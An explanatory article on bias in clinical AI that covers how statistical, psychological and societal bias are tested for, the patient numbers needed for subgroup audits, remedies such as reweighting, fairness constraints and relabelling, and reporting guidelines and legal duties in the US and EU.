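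A model can also harm a review before anyone writes a summary, by discarding relevant articles. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* found that one mode of GPT-5 excluded too many articles, while another often included too many. Human reviewers can remove an irrelevant article later, but they may never learn of a relevant one that the model rejected. Such rejections cause selection bias among studies, just as recruitment software can cause it among patients.

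When a model combines studies, it can also drop the details that show whom a finding applies to. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the abstracts of the studies behind 44 systematic reviews, each on children, adults or older adults, and measured what share of the age descriptions in the published review's abstract also appeared in the model's version. That share was lowest for reviews of adults. The paper is inconsistent about which age groups had the most invented details, and its measure counts a correct detail as invented if the published abstract left it out. The models, which included GPT-4.1 Nano, were also small or old. The loss of age information is the firmer result, and it matters because a dose that is safe for adults may harm a child.

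## How can each kind of bias be tested for and reduced?

Each kind of bias is measured against a different standard, so a test for one can miss the others. Researchers test for statistical bias by comparing a model's estimates with the truth in new patients. They test for psychological bias by running experiments with the people who use the model. They test for societal bias by comparing results between groups of patients and checking whether the label means the same thing in each group.

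### Matching the test to the bias

| Kind of bias | Main test | What a pass leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | External validation on patients from other places, all with a soundly established diagnosis | Whether performance differs between groups, and whether doctors use the output well |
| Psychological | Random assignment of doctors to work with or without the model, with blinded assessors | Whether the model's advice will be as good in the clinic, and for every group |
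| Societal | Separate results for each group, and a review of the label | Whether the results hold at another hospital, and how doctors will respond to the output |

A low risk-of-bias rating on PROBAST+AI likewise concerns only how far readers can trust the estimate of performance.

An external validation can produce a good overall figure while the model fails one group. Suppose a group makes up a share *x* of the ill patients. Its sensitivity is lowest when the model detects every ill patient outside the group, so that all the missed cases fall inside it:

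lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/x

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays. The program's average sensitivity across 27 studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also made up 47% of the ill patients, the program's sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the ill patients, it could be zero. These figures are lower limits rather than estimates, and nothing suggests that the program performs this badly, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

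Results for each group can also mislead if the records miss more illness in one group than in another. Researchers therefore need to check the labels too, ideally by comparing them with an independent measure in some patients from each group. A counterfactual swap test is narrower still, showing only whether changing a demographic word changes the output.

### Why subgroup tests need so many patients

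Suppose researchers expect a sensitivity of about 85% and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of ill patients they need is

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

Sensitivity is measured only in people who are ill. If a group makes up 10% of a cohort and 5% of the group is ill, one participant in 200 is an ill member of that group. The cohort therefore needs about 39,000 people to include about 195 of them.

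| Group's share of the cohort | Share of the group who are ill | Cohort needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1,960 |
| 50% | 5% | 7,840 |
| 10% | 20% | 9,800 |
| 10% | 5% | 39,200 |
| 10% | 1% | 196,000 |

Researchers can reduce these numbers by recruiting directly from the small group. In the 39,200 example, they would need only 3,920 of its members. Recruiting people already known to be ill would lower the number further but could bring back spectrum bias.

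Detecting a difference between two groups takes more patients than estimating the sensitivity in one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For equal numbers of ill patients in each group, an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% significance level, it becomes

ill patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

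Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities. If they are 85% and 80%, each group needs about 900 ill patients, which means 18,000 people per group when 5% are ill. With 196 ill patients per group, researchers would detect the five-point gap only about a quarter of the time.

A small test that finds "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a model is fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit that finds no disparity has at least three possible explanations: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. In their simulations, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity classified all 144 standard cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of proxy variables, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault and gave no warning.

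Singh and colleagues suggest that developers who want to demonstrate fairness could reverse the burden of proof. They would assume that the gap is larger than some tolerable size, and call the model fair only if the data contradict that assumption. A small study would then make it harder, rather than easier, to claim fairness. Someone still has to decide what gap is tolerable, and Singh and colleagues suggest using the existing standard of care as a guide.

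Few published studies include enough patients to compare groups reliably. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies, published up to November 2024, that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 gave results for groups defined by sex, age or race along with the number of patients in each, and only eight did so for race. Neither newer studies nor those paid for by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to give subgroup results. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may have been too small to compare men and women. One had 1,232 patients, but separate estimates for each sex would have required about 2,800.

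When a group is too small to study alone, researchers can also use data from other patients. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes estimating a group's results with a second statistical model, and *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) develops estimators for very small groups. Using other patients' data generally narrows the margin of error, but if the group differs from everyone else in an unexpected way, it can pull the estimate towards the average and hide that difference.

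### Coarse, missing and wrong categories

A broad category can hide differences in a model's performance, even in a large study. Suppose 80% of the cancer patients recorded as "Asian" have ancestors from one region, and a model detects 90% of their cancers but only 60% of those in the other 20% of patients. The sensitivity for the whole category is 84%, which would look reassuring if the sensitivity across all patients were 85%.

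Finer categories help researchers detect such gaps, but they make each group smaller and are not always the best for training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments that treated Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups or more than ten. Training with the finest categories did not always produce the smallest gap in sensitivity between those fine groups.

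Race may also be the wrong category. *Benchmarking bias* (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) discusses a mammography model that is less accurate for dense breasts, which are more common in Asian and Black women. Adjusting the model's output by race would cause false alarms in Black women with low breast density, and the model would still miss cancers in white women with dense breasts. Adjusting by density would address the cause. The paper also reports a 23% difference in a chest X-ray model's sensitivity and specificity between two types of X-ray machine, which a comparison by race or sex might not reveal.

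Software can search for patient groups that nobody defined in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an algorithm sorted the patients in a study of enlarged hearts into groups among which the model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. The recorded X-ray angle was associated with a difference of only 12 percentage points. The extremes partly reflect the choice of cut-off, because the group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of under 2%, meaning the model flagged nearly everyone in it. But the AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. A hospital would still need to work out what the patients in a badly served group have in common before it could help them.

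These comparisons are possible only if hospitals record who belongs to which group. Only 45 of the 545 radiology studies included race or ethnicity figures. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, note that data from underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or inaccurate. Dataset makers sometimes merge small groups into "other", or remove people who do not fit a category, such as those who are neither male nor female.

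Errors in recorded group membership tend to make a performance gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. If a random 20% of the cancer patients recorded in each group really belong to the other, the measured rates are 86% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) presents methods for improving such comparisons when group membership is uncertain, but they require some knowledge of how often the records are wrong, which hospitals may not have. Asking patients directly is usually better, though some will reasonably decline if they fear how others might use the answer.

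### How good is the evidence for remedies?

If a model's scores are too high for everyone, as in the skin-cancer classifier trained at a hospital clinic, developers can recalibrate it by lowering all the scores until they match the local frequency of disease. This corrects the statistical bias but does not change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot fix poor rankings. Reducing psychological bias means changing how people work with the model, and the measured gains are modest, as with the explanations in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

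Most research on remedies concerns societal bias. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Of these, 86% reported that their method had reduced bias, three reported that it was ineffective, and two found no effect.

This success rate probably greatly overstates how well the methods work. The studies had no common definition of success, and none consulted patients or clinicians about how large a reduction would matter. All used past data, and none tested its method in clinical use. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that researchers published their successes more readily than their failures. Their classification is also debatable. They list Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost-prediction algorithm as finding no effect, although changing the label in that study nearly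 doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

Later studies often omit the information needed to judge a remedy. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of 87 fairness studies, found that only 25% reported both a remedy's effect and the resulting loss of accuracy in the same patients. Only 44% gave a margin of error for each group's results.

The strongest evidence that a correction can change what patients receive comes from the American kidney waiting list, where transplants among Black candidates rose after hospitals began restoring those candidates' lost waiting time. This remedy did more than adjusting a model can do, because it changed a rule and compensated people for the rule's past effects.

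### Collecting more data

Collecting more data from a group that a model serves badly helps most when the existing data include few of its members and their disease looks different from other patients'. Collection can be slow and expensive, especially if specialists have to label each case, and it will not close a performance gap caused by uninformative variables or faulty records.

Developers have cheaper ways to widen the range of patients in their training data. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients, and a central computer combines what the copies have learned. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also describes the use of artificial images. One team altered the pigmentation in retinal photographs to make a more balanced training set.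 Such images may teach a model to ignore pigmentation, but they cannot show it signs of disease that were absent from the original photographs.

Another option is transfer learning, which two studies reviewed by Gadhoumi and colleagues used. Developers first train a model on a large dataset, then adjust it using the small group's records. Unlike a separate model for the small group, the adjusted model keeps the patterns that the groups share.

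### Reweighting

Instead of collecting more data, developers can make each patient from a small group count for more. They multiply that patient's squared error by a weight *w* in the sum that training minimises:

Σ w × (f(x) − y)²

If 900 patients come from group A and 100 from group B, a weight of 9 for each patient in B gives the groups equal influence. In the blood-marker example, this would have the same effect as training on equal numbers, which narrowed the gap in sensitivity but raised the overall error.

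Reweighting adds no information, so it also increases variance. Statisticians estimate the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 360

Weighting the 1,000 patients so that both groups count equally gives an average about as precise as one from 360 unweighted patients. A flexible model may also fit the peculiarities of the 100 patients for whom its errors count nine times.

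Changing the data before training has had mixed results. Every study in the 2026 review that did this reported success. Yang and colleagues describe a project that duplicated clinical trials with more female participants to improve predictions for women, but the gain was only slight. Resampling did not significantly reduce the bias in the cardiovascular study that Mihan and colleagues describe.

### Fairness constraints in training

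Developers can also penalise unequal results during training. They add the gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one version of a model has an error of 10% and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error of 11% and a gap of 5. With λ at zero, training selects the first version. With λ at 0.1, the totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 12 and 11.5, so it selects the second. Choosing λ is a moral judgement, although it appears in the software as a technical setting.

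Adversarial training, a variation on this idea, uses a second network to predict each patient's group from the first network's internal representation. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts correctly. This is meant to remove demographic shortcuts, but it can worsen calibration within groups.

All nine studies in the review that changed the training procedure reported success. These results may not carry over to other hospitals, as the chest X-ray experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed. Training that penalises only the gap in sensitivity between groups can also narrow it by making the model worse for the group it served better. Developers therefore need to publish each group's sensitivity before and after the change, as well as the size of the gap.

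### Separate cut-offs and recalibration

A finished model can be adjusted without retraining. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group, which requires knowing each patient's group at the time of use. Roy and colleagues compared this with recalibrating the scores separately in each group. They measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps between groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate.

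Across 48 runs on simulated patients, separate cut-offs reduced this measure every time, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. Recalibration made the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it reduced the measure in only 19 of the 48 runs, which is no better than chance. This is expected because calibration conflicts with equal error rates. The simulation was also an easy test of both methods, since the test patients came from the same simulated population as those used for the adjustment.

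A cut-off chosen for a small group is unreliable. If a group has only 20 ill patients and a cut-off catches 17 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. Hospitals that use separate cut-offs for different groups also have to justify treating two patients differently when their estimated risk is the same.

A cut-off that is fair this year may not stay fair, so hospitals need to keep checking. Only 8% of the 87 fairness studies reported any monitoring over time or after deployment. Roy and colleagues tested a common monitoring method that adds up small departures from normal and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. How often it raised false alarms or missed changes depended far more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. A hospital would therefore have to set the alarm level using data from its own patients.

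### Choosing a new label

If the label is wrong for one group, the other remedies can make a model reproduce the error more accurately. Replacing the label addresses the cause, and it produced some of the largest measured effects in this field, including the 84% fall in excess illness for the care-management algorithm and the gains from training on reported knee pain.

Despite these results, only three of the 35 studies in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues changed the outcome that the model predicted. Changing the outcome requires a better measure, which the records may not contain. It can also make the model worse at its original task, such as predicting costs, though that hardly matters for a programme meant to help the sickest patients.

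A new label also helps people a racial correction would miss. Heming and colleagues note that raising Black patients' scores in the cost model would not help poor patients of other races, who may also receive less care than they need.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report

Readers can judge a test or a remedy only if its authors describe it fully. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published a checklist of 27 main items for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Several items concern the three kinds of bias:

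- For statistical bias, authors should justify the number of patients, explain how they handled missing data, and describe differences between the development and test data.
- For psychological bias, they should report any blinding of the people who assessed outcomes. If the assessment required judgement, they should give the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics.
- For societal bias, they should describe known health inequalities, state whether they assessed outcomes consistently across groups, explain any methods for improving fairness, and give performance with confidence intervals for key groups.

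The checklist covers what researchers should report, not how they should build a model, and completing it does not make a study sound. For example, an author who reports using no method to address fairness has met the requirement.

Reviews that apply the checklist find that authors seldom report on fairness. Of the 36 studies in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, one considered health inequalities. None of the 17 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* mentioned methods for addressing fairness, and only three explained their sample size. Reporting is little better in research on language models. Of the nine studies of models that read pathology reports in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, one fully reported its approach to fairness and six did not report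 on it at all.

*Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that eight of 121 studies reported results by group or tried to reduce bias, and another 105 did not mention equity. It did not rely on the checklist to assess this.

Authors do much better on the basics. Smiley and colleagues found that every cancer study they reviewed stated its objectives and described its data sources and participants. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, a review of 13 studies of chronic lung disease, reports average completeness of 54.3%, with fairness and sample size among the weak points. Many of the studies in these reviews probably predate the checklist, so the low figures do not show that authors are ignoring it. Reviewers have also scored adherence to the checklist in different ways. De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues have since published a scoring tool with 136 elements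 in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which should make comparisons over time more reliable.

### What STANDING Together asks of datasets

TRIPOD+AI applies to studies, but a flaw in a dataset can affect every study that uses it. The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues developed with more than 350 people from 58 countries, address such flaws. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who create health datasets, and the other 11 are for people who use them.

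Dataset creators should describe which groups are in the data, which are missing and why, and how many people are categorized as "unknown" or "other". They should explain who chose the labels and point out any at high risk of bias, such as proxies. Developers using a dataset documented this way would learn that cost reflects access to care as well as need, or that oximeter readings are less accurate on dark skin.

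Users should decide in advance which groups might be at risk, report performance for each with a margin of error, and then look for problems in other groups. They should also disclose any method they used to change performance across groups. The recommendations do not endorse such methods because researchers are still working out whether they are valid.

Few dataset creators seem to provide this information in a standard form. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the recommendations for creators into 51 pieces of information and looked for each in five existing templates for describing datasets. Healthsheet covered the most, with 29. Thirteen, including possible bias from the labelling process, were in none of the five. After a wide search, the team found 260 completed templates, only 18 of which described health datasets. Some creators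 may give the same details in an ordinary article, which the search would have missed, but a developer would then have to hunt for them.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Walston and colleagues note that FDA clearance, or the CE mark that products need for sale in Europe, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

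In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. An X-ray model with no such input may fall outside the duty to identify tools, even if it can be used to predict race from the image, but the general ban still applies to it.

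Federal transparency requirements are becoming narrower. Another 2024 rule required certified health-record software to show users how the developers of its predictive tools had addressed fairness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) advises hospital leaders to demand transparency directly from vendors, partly through contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small clinic can.

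Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which reduces one obstacle to testing by group.

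These duties do not yet apply. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which include many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.
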